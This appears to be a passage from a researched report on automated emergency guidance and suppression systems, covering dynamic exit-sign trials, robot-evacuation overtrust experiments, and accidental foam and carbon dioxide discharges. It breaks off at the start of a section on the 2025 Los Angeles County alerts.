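The European Union funded GETAWAY, a research project on exit signs that ran from November 2011 to October 2014. Edwin Galea of the University of Greenwich led the work on the signs. His team put a row of lights into the arrow of the standard green running-man sign. When the alarm sounds, the lights flash in sequence so that the arrow seems to move.

Galea, Xie and Lawrence, in *Experimental and Survey Studies on the Effectiveness of Dynamic Signage Systems*, tested the sign on volunteers who did not know the building. Each person walked alone, wearing a small head-mounted camera. The researchers told them to get out quickly when the alarm sounded but did not mention signs. The first corridor ended at a T-junction with two similar corridors, and a flashing sign on the facing wall pointed left.

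The researchers analysed results from 53 people. Of these, 41 (77%) reported seeing the flashing sign, and all 41 went left. The other 12 split evenly between left and right. People who saw the sign chose a direction in 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 5.7 seconds for those who did not. In an earlier trial at the same junction with ordinary signs, about 38% of roughly 41 people noticed the sign.

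These figures depend mainly on people's answers to a questionnaire afterwards, which the researchers checked against the video where they could. Some people may have seen the sign but forgotten it. The flashing sign's advantage was smaller later in the route. At a set of three doors, 51% of people noticed the flashing sign above the correct door, compared with 39% for an ordinary sign, a difference that could be due to chance.

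The perfect compliance at the junction is limited evidence that people will follow a sign, because turning left took no extra effort. At the three doors, the exit was to one side and another door was straight ahead, and three of the 24 people who noticed the sign still chose the door straight ahead.

### Marking an exit as closed

A moving arrow can draw attention to a route, but a sign also needs a way to warn people not to use one. The Greenwich team showed four designs in an online survey and asked people to write down what each one meant. Galea, Xie and colleagues report the final results in *An International Survey and Full-Scale Evacuation Trial*. There were 613 respondents, though not all of them answered every question.

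A large red cross over the whole sign did best, with 92% of 581 people understanding that the route was closed. Fewer people understood the other designs: 76% for a circle with a slash, the usual symbol for "forbidden", and 58% for a cross over only the running figure. Just over half of the respondents worked in fire safety, but 92% of the others also understood the large cross. A few people thought it meant that the sign was out of order or that they should stay in the building. All the respondents had time to think, with no smoke or crowd around them.

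Flashing can make a warning harder to understand. Galea told CFPA Europe in *The signs are clear. So why do people still miss the exits?* (2026) that his research had also tested flashing "NO EXIT" signs, and that people thought the flashing was a malfunction. The GETAWAY team therefore kept most of the lights in the red cross steady and made only those at the ends flash.

### The station evacuations

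The team then tested the signs on a crowd at Sant Cugat station, near Barcelona. The platform is about 38 metres long and has four exits, A to D, of which B is a lift. The researchers spread volunteers along the platform, facing the track as if waiting for a train, and sounded a voice alarm. About 90% of the volunteers had rarely or never used the station.

With ordinary signs, 137 of 139 people took their nearest exit, and the platform was empty in 45 seconds. A week later, the researchers put red crosses over Exits A, B and C and a flashing green arrow over Exit D, which was at one end of the platform. This time 95 of 152 people (63%) left by Exit D.

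That overstates how many people the signs redirected, because Exit D was already the nearest for 52 of the 95. Of the 100 people who were closer to another exit, 43 went to D and 57 left through an exit despite its red cross. In the questionnaire, 76% of the people who left through an exit with a red cross said they had noticed the signs.

The researchers suspected two causes. People near a red cross may not have been able to see the green arrow at the far end, so they knew which exit to avoid but not where to go. The voice alarm also told everyone to leave "by your nearest exit", which contradicted the signs. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*, by Galea, Xie and colleagues, describes three further trials in 2014 that used signs combining a red cross for closed exits with an arrow towards the open one. Two of the three trials also dropped "nearest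 exit" from the voice message.

| Trial | Signs | Voice message | People counted | Went to Exit D despite being nearer another exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2013 | Ordinary | "Nearest exit" | 139 | Almost none |
| 2 June 2013 | Cross or arrow | "Nearest exit" | 152 | 43% |
| 31 May 2014 | Cross and arrow together | "Nearest exit" | 168 | 49% |
| 1 June 2014 | Cross and arrow together | "Leave immediately" | 139 | 58% |
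| 1 June 2014, everyone at the far end | Cross and arrow together | "Leave immediately" | 64 | 66% |

Each of the middle three percentages describes only 100 to 110 people, so the rises from 43% to 49% and from 49% to 58% could each be due to chance. The combined rise of 15 points is less likely to be, but it is less certain than if everyone had chosen independently, because people copied one another. In the June 2013 trial, one person at the far end chose Exit D and directed several others there.

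Most people in the last trial started a short walk away from Exit A, which gave them more time to read its sign as they approached. All 42 who passed Exit A continued past two more exits to reach Exit D.

Redirecting people also slowed the evacuation. In the June 2013 trial, the platform took 83 seconds to clear instead of 45, mainly because some people walked its whole length. The delay is worthwhile only if the nearer exits are dangerous. In 2014 the scenario was a luggage fire beside Exit A, and between 19% and 34% of people in each trial still left through it. There was no smoke to deter them, so fewer people would probably use that exit in a real fire.

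In the full GETAWAY system, software counts people in security camera footage and matches readings from fire detectors to a library of simulated fires. It then simulates several evacuation plans and ranks them by factors such as expected deaths, injuries and evacuation time. A human controller makes the final choice, which is what this report earlier called human confirmation.

### How the Hong Kong tunnel signs choose a direction

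A newer system from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University removes the controller. Wong, Wang and colleagues, in *Safe evacuation framework with intelligent dynamic exit sign system*, published the design in 2025. It uses fixed rules and no AI:

1. Each ceiling sensor has one threshold for smoke and another for heat. If a reading passes either, the network leaves its low-power standby mode and the signs become active.
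2. A triggered sensor closes every escape route that passes it.
3. For each direction in which a sign can point, a server checks whether any exit is still reachable. If so, the sign shows a "persuasive" pattern, such as a moving green arrow. If not, it shows a "dissuasive" pattern, such as a red cross.
4. A sign goes back to its ordinary static display if all its directions are dissuasive, or if the sign itself is within the area that a triggered sensor covers.

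The researchers tried these rules in a model tunnel 1.7 metres long, one-fiftieth of full size, using candles to represent burning vehicles. They could not obtain smoke detectors small enough, so they used four heat sensors (A to D) with a threshold of 58 °C. Three signs (X, Y and Z) hung between the sensors. An exit door was between X and Y, and the researchers assumed more exits beyond both ends of the model.

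In one of the five tests, a "bus" burned under sensor D, to the right of sign Z.

| Time | Sensors above 58 °C | Sign X | Sign Y | Sign Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 s | None | Static | Static | Static |
| 3 to 24 s | D | Green both ways | Green left, red right | Green left, red right |
| From 25 s | C and D | Green both ways | Green left, red right | Static |

At 3 seconds, the heat at D closed the route to the right, so Y and Z directed people left towards the door. By 25 seconds, hot air had spread along the ceiling to sensor C, between Y and Z. Both directions from Z were then closed, so Z became an ordinary sign again. X and Y did not change, because their routes to the door were still clear.

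In all five tests, the signs showed the patterns the rules required and changed within a tenth of a second of a sensor crossing its threshold, so the electronics and code worked. The tests give little indication of how quickly the signs would change in a real tunnel, because the candles represented vehicles that had already been burning for about four minutes. The tests left out the earlier period, when a fire is small and people most need to start moving.

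In the Hong Kong design, a high temperature reading from one sensor was enough to close a route, with no second sensor or person to check it. In a real tunnel, a faulty sensor beside an exit door could therefore turn people away from a usable exit.

### When no route is safe

Once smoke surrounds a sign, the system falls back to ordinary static signs. Wong and colleagues defend this on ethical grounds. Any arrow would then direct people through smoke, which they consider irresponsible even if the route offers a better chance of survival. Ordinary signs are also familiar and widely accepted. The researchers suggest that loudspeaker announcements could add advice.

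A static sign still directs people, possibly toward the fire. In the bus test, the fire was to the right of sign Z, while the hot air to its left lay between the sign and a working exit. The system had the information to tell these two hazards apart, since D had crossed the threshold 22 seconds before C. A static sign doesn't use that information, and if its fixed arrows point both ways, one of them points at the burning bus. People nearby also couldn't tell that the sign no longer reflected the sensor readings, because it would look the same as usual.

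A sign visibly out of use might mislead people less, but it would give those in smoke no guidance. A loudspeaker message from an operator watching the tunnel would be better than either, provided an operator is on duty and can see through the smoke.

The team had not built several parts of the design that it describes:

- **Camera input.** Cameras could show where people are and which exits are crowded. The working system has no information about people at all.
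- **Prediction of how the fire will spread.** The signs respond only after a sensor has crossed its threshold. In the bus test, Z directed people left for 22 seconds, towards a place that then became too hot.
- **Rerouting when a sensor fails.** The researchers regard a sensor destroyed by heat as a sign of severe danger, but they had not yet programmed the signs to respond to one.

The most worrying of these gaps is the lack of a response to failed sensors. Under the published rule, a route is open unless a sensor on it has triggered. If a sensor lost its connection before reaching 58 °C, its route would therefore stay marked as safe. This is the same mistake as assuming the air is clean because a forest sensor has sent no data.

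### Planning for people who ignore the signs

The tunnel rules only determine whether an exit is reachable. In a crowded building, sending everyone to the same reachable exit can cause a jam, so other researchers also account for how many people each door can let through. *IoT-based Emergency Evacuation Systems* (Moghaddam, 2020) divides a building into small cells and time into short slots, then calculates how many people should move between cells in each slot to empty the building fastest. But Moghaddam cautions that people may not leave at once or follow the recommended path.

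Suppose 300 people are beside Exit 1, and Exit 2 is a 30-second walk away. Each door lets one person through per second. If everyone uses Exit 1, the evacuation takes 300 seconds. If signs send 135 people to Exit 2 and all of them obey, the last person goes through each door at 165 seconds.

If only 43% obey, as in the June 2013 station trial, just 58 people go to Exit 2 and the evacuation takes 242 seconds. A planner who expected this could direct all 300 people to Exit 2, so that 129 went and the evacuation took 171 seconds. But if everyone obeyed, Exit 2 would need 330 seconds, longer than if there had been no changing signs. The best direction depends on how many people will follow it, and that can change with the wording of an announcement. Live counts at the doors would let the system correct its directions, which is one reason to add cameras.

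### A robot that had already gone the wrong way

The station trials suggest that people follow guidance too little, but an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) suggests that they sometimes follow it too much. The experiment used a robot controlled by a hidden researcher, not by artificial intelligence.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, mostly students, who were not told the purpose of the study. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each person to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and a researcher said it had broken down.

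While the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. Half of them had seen it perform badly as a guide a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried other kinds of failure on small groups. In one test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Some people still followed its directions, and most did not leave the way they had come in.

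Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World that of 42 people overall, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). If the 42 include the 26 from the main experiment, all of whom followed it, then 11 of the other 16 did too.

The figure of "all 26" may omit some participants. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology blog, reports that 30 people took part, of whom 26 followed the robot, two stayed in the room and two were excluded for unrelated reasons. By that count, 26 of 28 followed it.

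### Reasons to doubt the result

All 26 people followed the robot, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 100% for the true share. For the 13 who had seen the robot give poor guidance, the interval is about 75% to 100%. The sample is therefore large enough to show that most people like these would follow the robot in this situation. It is much less certain that they resemble people in a real fire.

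According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers themselves raised several objections. Participants may not have believed they were in danger, and young students may trust technology more than other people do. Some may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment.

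Another problem with the main result is that following the robot was a reasonable way to avoid the smoke, even if the robot had been clumsy earlier. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the marked entrance, and the robot pointed away from it to a different exit. The dark room test is much better evidence of overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. However, only a few people faced that test.

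### Later and related experiments

The same researchers found nearly the opposite in a computer game. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people online had 60 seconds to escape a virtual office building or "die". Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide. The robot led some players straight to the exit, but for others it wandered or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

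Of the 129 players, about 70% chose the robot in the first round. In the second round, 31 of the 60 players in the analysis whose robot had failed them chose it again, compared with 29 of the 30 whose robot had done well. In another version, with 106 players and a bonus of up to a dollar instead of a threat to survival, 42 of 60 people chose a robot that had failed them.

One explanation for the difference is that danger makes people rely more on a guide. *The Development of Overtrust*, a paper on the psychology of trust in robots, suggests this and adds that frightened people may be glad to hand over responsibility. A simpler explanation is the timing of the robot's mistakes. In the game, the robot failed during the emergency, whereas at Georgia Tech it usually failed on a dull errand beforehand, and people may not have seen that failure as relevant to a fire. This fits the researchers'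 observation that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

The decisions in the two experiments also differed. Players chose calmly from a menu before the timer started, while the volunteers opened a door, found smoke and saw a robot pointing. A real fire is more like the second situation, although a building's occupants might have had months to form an opinion of the robot.

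*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated emergency in which a robot directed people one way while the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. That would help when the robot is right, but a convincing explanation could put people in danger when the robot is wrong.

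*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality test designed to address the objection that people follow a robot because they think they must. The robot first encourages participants to explore on their own and tells them they may leave by any exit. It then makes two obvious navigation errors. After a gunman attacks, it eventually tries to lead participants past nearby exits towards the danger. In a comparison condition, the robot switches off when the attack starts, to show what people do without guidance.

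The researchers report that people took the virtual attack seriously and behaved much as in earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures for how many followed the robot. A gunman is also a different threat from a fire, because hiding can be sensible during an attack but fatal in a fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by some of the same researchers, describes the effects of the type of emergency, the robot's appearance and people's attitudes to automation as still speculative.

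A robot guide could also slow people down even when it points the right way. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may wait for a robot to arrive before leaving, or crowd around it and stop it from moving.

### Whether false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

People already ignore many warnings. According to Georgia Tech's account, occupants often stay put when a fire alarm sounds. Galea told CFPA Europe that people stop noticing exit signs because they see them every day and almost never need them, which he calls "learned irrelevance". Survivors of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center described walking past emergency exits.

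Frequent false alarms could plausibly have the same effect, but the robot experiments are only indirect evidence. In the game, a single failure made about half of the players give up on the robot, which suggests that trust can fall very quickly. However, those players lost the round because of the failure, whereas a false fire alarm usually means a few minutes in a car park. At Georgia Tech, by contrast, 13 people followed a robot that had just failed in front of them. Neither experiment exposed anyone to a series of false alarms over months, so neither can show how many it takes before people stop leaving the building.

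Even a small loss of trust after a false alarm can cost more than the lost work time. In an invented example, a false alarm sends 500 office workers outside for 15 minutes. If their time is worth $40 an hour, that costs $5,000. Suppose the false alarm also makes 5% of them ignore the next alarm, there is a 2% chance of a serious fire before their trust recovers, and two more people would die in such a fire if everyone ignored the alarm. The false alarm then causes an average of 0.002 deaths. At $10 million per death, that is $20,000, four times the cost of the lost time.

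Nobody has measured the 5% figure used here, and the answer changes in proportion to it. Building managers could estimate it by recording how many people leave, and how quickly, each time an alarm sounds. Mistaken mass alerts, such as those in Los Angeles County in January 2025, carry the same risk for a much larger population.

### Which directions a machine can give on its own

Making people more obedient is an improvement only if the directions are usually right. Let *q* be the chance that a direction is wrong, B the benefit to someone who follows a right one, and H the harm to someone who follows a wrong one. Following helps on average when:

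*q* < B/(B + H)

Suppose a correct direction lowers a person's risk of death by 1 percentage point and a wrong one raises it by 4. Following directions then lowers the average risk only if fewer than 20% of them are wrong. If 10% are wrong, there are on average five fewer deaths per 1,000 people who obey, and if 30% are wrong, there are five more. If twice as many people obey, the number of lives saved or lost also doubles.

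Ideally, people would follow correct directions and reject wrong ones, but they can do that only if they can tell the difference. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to recognise their own errors and warn the people around them. A sign could similarly show when it has lost contact with its sensors. A guide that fails without warning is the most dangerous kind because smoke limits how much people can check for themselves.

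Flashing the arrow on an ordinary exit route makes the sign easier to notice without redirecting anyone, so there is little reason to wait for a person to approve it. A red cross is riskier because it closes a route that people would otherwise have used.

Waiting for approval to show a red cross can also be dangerous. At 1.2 metres per second, someone walks 36 metres during a 30-second check and may go through a door beyond which they can no longer see the sign. The case for showing the cross immediately is strongest when another exit is close and working sensors show that the way to it is clear. In a road tunnel with exit doors 100 metres apart, a mistaken cross then adds up to about 80 seconds of walking in clean air, whereas people could walk into smoke if a necessary cross is not shown.

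If the sensors on the other route have failed or disagree, a mistaken cross could send people from a safe exit into a fire. A controller who has a camera view and a loudspeaker should decide whether to show the cross, if one is available. The designers still have to choose what the signs will show if nobody answers.

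## Accidental discharges of automatic fire suppression

Foam and gas fire suppression systems have operated automatically for decades, using conventional detectors and control panels rather than AI. They provide a long record of irreversible actions taken without human confirmation. A foam system can fill an aircraft hangar, and a carbon dioxide system can make the air in a room deadly, before anyone has checked whether there is a fire.

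### What set off the foam in aircraft hangars

Many large hangars have foam systems because spilled fuel can burn across the floor. In *Review of Foam Fire Suppression System Discharges in Aircraft Hangars*, Milke, Brondum and colleagues (2021) collected discharge reports from the US Department of Defense and commercial airlines. Of the 233 discharges from 2004 to 2020, one was a response to a fire, 201 were accidental and 31 had no known cause.

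The systems' precision was between about 0.4%, if none of those 31 involved a fire, and about 14%, if all of them did. It was probably close to 0.4%, because a report would likely mention a fire.

| Cause of accidental discharge | Number |
|---|---|
| Failure of the suppression system | 88 |
| Weather | 40 |
| Human error or malice | 36 |
| Error during inspection, testing or maintenance | 22 |
| False detection | 10 |
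| Several causes | 5 |

A perfect fire detector would have prevented only the 10 discharges caused by false detections and perhaps the five with several causes, about 7% of the total. It could have prevented more only if the system had required it to confirm a fire before every release of foam. The study does not identify what failed in the 88 system failures, so it is hard to know how many of them this requirement would have prevented.

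The University of Maryland study has several weaknesses. Its sponsor, Poole Fire Protection, also reviewed it. Reporting was uneven, with 99 of the 201 accidents falling in 2014 to 2016 and only four in 2019, so the upward trend the researchers fitted may reflect better record-keeping. They did not count the hangars with foam systems, so nobody can calculate a rate per hangar. They also recorded only discharges, so a fire in which the foam failed to start would not appear.

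Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 245 discharges since the 1960s, but its counts by cause add up to 248. It also counts five fuel spills inside hangars in nearly five years, but its table of spills outside hangars includes 20 under "Aircraft Maintenance or Defueling in Hangar". Spills in hangars may therefore be about five times as common as the study concludes. These discrepancies don't change the finding that accidental discharges far outnumbered responses to fires.

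The accidents caused one death and at least 21 injuries. Damage averaged $107,000 in the 89 reports that included a figure, excluding cleanup, which can be expensive. In August 2024, a hangar system in Brunswick, Maine, released 1,450 gallons (5,490 litres) of foam concentrate mixed with 50,000 gallons (190,000 litres) of water, according to Insurance Journal. The foam contained PFAS, a group of chemicals associated with several cancers, and the state advised people to eat little or no fish from four nearby bodies of water. An inspection a year earlier had found sensors that didn't work, but the site's managers had been unable to book a technician. Investigators had not yet established whether those faults caused the release.

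### The 1998 carbon dioxide release in Idaho

On 28 July 1998, 13 workers were switching off electrical equipment in Building 648 at a US government laboratory in Idaho before maintenance. A carbon dioxide system protected the room from fire. According to the EPA's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, a concentration above 17% can kill within a minute, and a system that floods a whole room needs at least 34%.

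According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report of the July 28, 1998 Fatality* (1998), an operator asked at a briefing on the afternoon of the accident whether the crew should remove the electric control heads that open the gas cylinders. The operator was told that disabling the release in the control panel's software would be enough. Shortly after 6:10 p.m., the crew opened the last of eight circuit breakers. Within seconds, gas poured into the room without an alarm and reduced visibility to almost nothing.

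Eight people escaped, but five lost consciousness inside. Co-workers without breathing equipment pulled out three of the five, and a fire crew brought out the other two. One of those two, an electrician, died.

The department's investigators reproduced the release by opening a breaker, and suspected that a voltage surge had set it off. Further tests by the site's contractor and two independent laboratories found a different cause, a design defect in the panel. Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Identification of the Specific Mechanism by which the CO2 System* (1999) explains how it worked:

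1. When the mains power went off, the panel took one to three seconds to switch to its batteries.
2. In that gap, the supply to the panel's microprocessor fell from 5 volts to about 3, below its working range, and the chip produced random electrical pulses.
3. Some of these pulses happened to match the command to release the gas.
4. The release circuit still had more than 20 volts, enough to open the cylinders.

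Disabling the release in software made no difference, because the pulses bypassed the program. They also bypassed the program's warning alarm and 30-second delay.

An attempt to make the panel more reliable had exposed the defect. The site required 60 hours of backup power, so the panel needed larger batteries and an external charger. The manufacturer instructed installers to cut a wire link when they fitted this charger. In panels with the standard charger, battery current flowed through that link and kept the microprocessor running during the gap.

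Two major testing organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, had certified the panel. The defect was easy to miss because it appeared only some of the time. In more than 1,000 tests of vulnerable set-ups, cutting the power triggered a release just over 30 times, or about 3%. More than 600 tests with the standard charger and good batteries produced no releases. At the 3% rate, an installer would have to cut the power about 100 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a release.

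The government's investigators had strongly criticised the contractor's safety management, so the contractor had a reason to blame the panel. But the independent laboratories found the same fault in other panels, which makes the technical explanation convincing. The fault doesn't explain why the workers had no protection when the panel failed.

Two simple measures, a pressure-triggered alarm and physical isolation of the system, could have saved the crew. A mechanical device held the gas back for 25 seconds after the cylinders opened, but nobody in the room knew the countdown had started. The original 1971 design included pressure switches that would have sounded an alarm as soon as gas entered the pipes, whatever the panel did, but nobody installed them then or during a 1997 upgrade. A 1982 site procedure required crews to isolate the system physically, and crews had locked it out for electrical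 work in the same building earlier in 1998.

The power cut also delayed the rescue. The van with the breathing equipment was behind an electric garage door that had lost power, and the door's manual opener was broken. This was a common-cause failure, because the same planned outage released the gas and blocked access to the rescue equipment.

The EPA found records of 51 incidents involving carbon dioxide fire suppression systems between 1975 and the late 1990s. They killed 72 people and injured 145. Maintenance and testing were the largest cause. The agency left out discharges that hurt nobody, so its figures can't show how often an accidental release is fatal.

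### The 2014 foam release at Eglin

On 8 January 2014, foam filled Hangar 130 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to a depth of about 17 feet (5 metres). The foam system's only automatic sign of fire was water flow in the ceiling sprinkler pipes. Water normally flows there because heat has opened a sprinkler, but a leak can produce the same signal.

Weaver (2014), in *Commander Directed Investigation Findings and Conclusions*, reports that trapped air in the pipes probably caused an earlier accidental discharge in 2012 by allowing a surge of water past the flow detector. The base then had new test lines fitted to let the air out. In January 2014, a long freeze cracked a valve on one of these lines, and water began to escape as the ice thawed, which led to the second discharge.

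Staff noticed the leak at about 11:05 a.m., some 18 minutes before the alarm. They covered parts of the aircraft because they feared a foam release, but nobody waited beside an abort button. When the alarm sounded, some people thought generator tests earlier that morning had set it off.

The alarm gave 30 seconds' warning. Two people reached abort buttons after foam had started to fall. One held a button for 20 to 40 seconds before leaving, and the other for about a minute. Once the foam valves had opened, someone had to hold a button for more than three minutes to be sure of stopping the flow. Even if one of the two people had started holding a button just after the valves opened, the foam would probably have been more than 10 feet (3 metres) deep by the time the flow stopped.

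After the 2012 discharge, an Air Force engineer had recommended making the valves close faster, but the base had not done so. None of the hangar workers interviewed had seen the contractor's slideshow on how the system worked.

Everyone evacuated safely. Later, four contractors who wanted to see the foam ignored instructions to stay out and entered by a third-floor walkway. They took a lift down to the ground floor, where foam poured in and blocked the sensor that allowed the doors to close. Two got out and raised the alarm. Rescuers found a third, who had kept a space clear in front of his face to breathe. They pulled out the fourth after he had been under the foam for about 1 hour and 19 minutes, and he died.

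Firefighters had not guarded every entrance, partly because they did not expect anyone to walk into the foam. By then they knew there was no fire, but the foam was still dangerous.

### What each safeguard costs in time

| Safeguard | Time added in a real fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of detector must agree | None if the second reacts first | No release if either one misses the fire |
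| Warning and delay | 30 seconds at Eglin; 55 seconds by design in Idaho | People must hear the alarm and be able to leave |
| Abort button | None unless someone presses it | Someone must reach it in time and know how it works |
| Physical lockout | As long as it takes a person to restore the system | No automatic protection during the work |

Weaver suggested releasing foam only when a second device, such as a flame detector, also indicated a fire. This would very probably have prevented the Eglin discharge, because a leaking pipe should not set off a flame detector. Dannaway, in *Aircraft Hangar High Expansion Foam Incident*, argues that waiting for the second device would add no delay, since flame detectors react at least as quickly as ceiling sprinklers. However, the system would be more likely to miss a fire, as is any system that requires two sensors to agree. A second detector would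 not have helped in Idaho, where the panel released the gas with no detector in alarm.

A delay before discharge protects people only if the warning works when the rest of the system has failed. In Idaho, the mechanical delay worked, but the alarm depended on the faulty panel. According to the EPA, one insurer suggests a device that lengthens the delay only when people are in the room. This would avoid slowing the response to a fire in an empty room, but the device would need a reliable way to tell that the room was empty.

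An abort button gives people a limited time to prevent a discharge. The Idaho system lacked one. At Eglin, people had 30 seconds to recognise the alarm, decide that it was false and cross a hangar of 90,600 square feet (8,400 square metres) to reach the button. Weaver recommended doubling the warning to a minute and explaining on the signs how long the foam takes to stop.

A closed valve between the cylinders and the room would have prevented the Idaho death whatever the panel did. Removing the control heads would also have prevented it, though someone could still have released the gas by hand. This kind of physical lockout doesn't affect normal operation, but while the valve is closed for maintenance, someone has to watch for fire and be ready to reopen it. If the crew forgets to reopen it afterwards, the building has no protection, so the U.S. Department of Energy proposed a valve that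 shows its position remotely.

### When automatic release is worth the risk

The argument for releasing foam without human confirmation is that aircraft burn quickly. Dannaway cites tests in which an aircraft's skin failed within 45 seconds of exposure to a fuel fire. He also cites a US Navy study which found that an aircraft 9 metres from the fire would probably escape damage if detection, activation and suppression together took less than 110 seconds. Sending someone to look could easily take most of that time.

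Eglin's system was too slow to meet either limit. Its flow detectors delayed their signal by 54 to 59 seconds to keep brief surges in water pressure from triggering the foam. The warning took another 30 seconds, and filling the pipes took 40 to 60. Foam would have started to fall about 124 to 149 seconds after a sprinkler opened. In tests after the accident, the flow detectors took 97 seconds to respond, which would have brought the total to about three minutes. The sprinklers would have been spraying water in the meantime, and the foam might still have protected the building and more distant aircraft. But the system provided little of the speed that is supposed to justify the dangers of automatic release.

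Some of this time could overlap if the foam outlets had valves, because the system could then fill its pipes during the warning. Similarly, a firefighting drone can fly to a fire while someone decides whether it should drop its water.

The earlier rule for deciding whether to wait for a person can give a rough idea of when automatic release is better than waiting. Among discharges with a known cause, 1 in 202 was a response to a fire, so releasing at once is better only if the delay in a real fire would do at least 201 times as much damage as a false release. If a false release does $107,000 of damage, the average in the Maryland study, the delay would have to do at least about $21.5 million.

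The threshold is higher when calculated from the military's own costs. *Navigating the Air Force Sundown Policy for Fire Suppression Systems*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, reports that 84 accidental activations over 15 years cost the government more than $24.5 million. That is about $292,000 each, which gives a threshold of about $59 million. The Maryland researchers counted 218 military discharges of all kinds over 17 years, so the two sources probably define an incident differently.

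Dannaway puts the price of one F-22 fighter at $150 million. If a minute's delay would destroy an F-22 that prompt foam would save, automatic release is worthwhile even though nearly every release is false. It is not worthwhile in a hangar with a few small private aircraft. Both thresholds are uncertain because they are based on a single fire. The 95% confidence interval for the share of real fires extends up to 2.7%, which would lower the thresholds by about four-fifths. Counting deaths and the full cost of cleanup would raise the thresholds.

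The calculation also depends on someone being there to check. In an empty hangar at night, waiting for someone to arrive could mean losing everything inside, and a false release is much less likely to hurt anyone.

Automatic release is easier to justify where fires are common. The EPA reports that a typical aluminium plant has about one fire a week, because the rolling process uses lubricants similar to kerosene. One company's carbon dioxide systems discharged about 600 times a year worldwide. Many systems in the metal industry direct the gas at a machine instead of flooding a room, and gas starts to leave the nozzles in under five seconds. The agency does not give the share of false discharges, but with fires this frequent, precision could be far higher than in hangars.

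### How the hangar rules changed

Weaver did not recommend ending automatic release at Eglin. After the accident, the Air Force surveyed its hangar systems worldwide and drew up revised design criteria, according to PHCPPros' *High Expansion Foam for DoD Aircraft Hangars Revisited*. A later military guide specification for Army and Air Force hangars, USACE's *High-Expansion Foam System, Fire Protection* (2019), covers both foam and the flame detectors that a two-trigger system like the one Dannaway describes would need.

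In November 2021, the Air Force went further with another type of foam, aqueous film-forming foam, which spreads in a thin layer over burning fuel. It ordered systems that use this foam to be removed by October 2024. SAME reports that the order followed a review of accidental activations, which had damaged more than 120 aircraft.

Civilian hangars largely follow NFPA 409, the National Fire Protection Association's hangar standard, where local authorities adopt it. Older editions required foam in many hangars. According to NATA (2021), a trade association for aviation businesses, the 2022 edition added several ways to avoid foam, including proposing a different design based on a risk assessment or installing floors that drain burning fuel away. AIN's *NFPA Removes Bizav Hangar Foam Requirement* (2021) notes that the local fire authority decides whether to approve an alternative design. Drainage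 floors are appealing because they have no foam to release by mistake.

The 2022 edition also exempted medium-sized (Group II) hangars whose operators ban hazardous work. NATA's *Aircraft Hangar Fire Protection Guidance* (2024) lists fuel transfer, welding, spray painting and fuel tank maintenance among the activities that rule out the exemption. This approach reduces the chance of a fire rather than making the automatic response more accurate, and it depends on people following the ban.

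NFPA's current *Standard on Aircraft Hangars* (2025) came out in December 2025. It raised the maximum door height for Group II hangars to 35 feet (10.7 metres), according to NATA (2026). The limit was 28 feet (8.5 metres) in the 2016 edition, so more hangars should now qualify for the exemption.

NATA proposed many of these changes, and its members save money if they don't have to install foam. The University of Maryland also produced an earlier study of hangar discharges for the association in 2019. Even so, the record of accidental discharges is lopsided enough to support alternatives. There is much less evidence on how foam performs in real hangar fires. Milke and colleagues searched ten years of national fire records and found 14 fires that involved an aircraft in a hangar or similar building. None of the records included whether the building had an automatic system or whether the system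 worked.

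## The Los Angeles County evacuation alerts of January 2025

Los Angeles County's evacuation alerts failed in two ways in January 2025. Early on 8 January, an evacuation order reached western Altadena almost four hours after sheriff's deputies had helped a resident there to escape. On the afternoon of 9 January, a warning meant for three communities went to nearly 10 million people. People, not artificial intelligence, decided to send these alerts, but a system that ordered evacuations automatically could fail in the same ways, because it would still need to locate the fire and get its message to the right phones.

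### How a decision reaches people's phones

The county divides its territory into evacuation zones. A warning tells the people in a zone to get ready to leave, and an order tells them to leave at once. In a letter to Robert Garcia, a congressman from Long Beach, Los Angeles County (2025) explained how decisions become alerts during a large emergency:

1. Commanders at the fire choose the zones.
2. A county representative at the command post passes their decision to the emergency operations centre.
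3. Staff there select the zones and write the message in software from Genasys, a company that sells alerting systems.
4. The software sends the message to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), the federal channel for local alerts, with a polygon that outlines the area.
5. Mobile networks deliver it as a Wireless Emergency Alert, which sounds on phones in the area even if their owners never signed up.

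The message can hold only 90 or 360 characters and no map, so the county adds a link to a web page.

### The warning that went to the whole county

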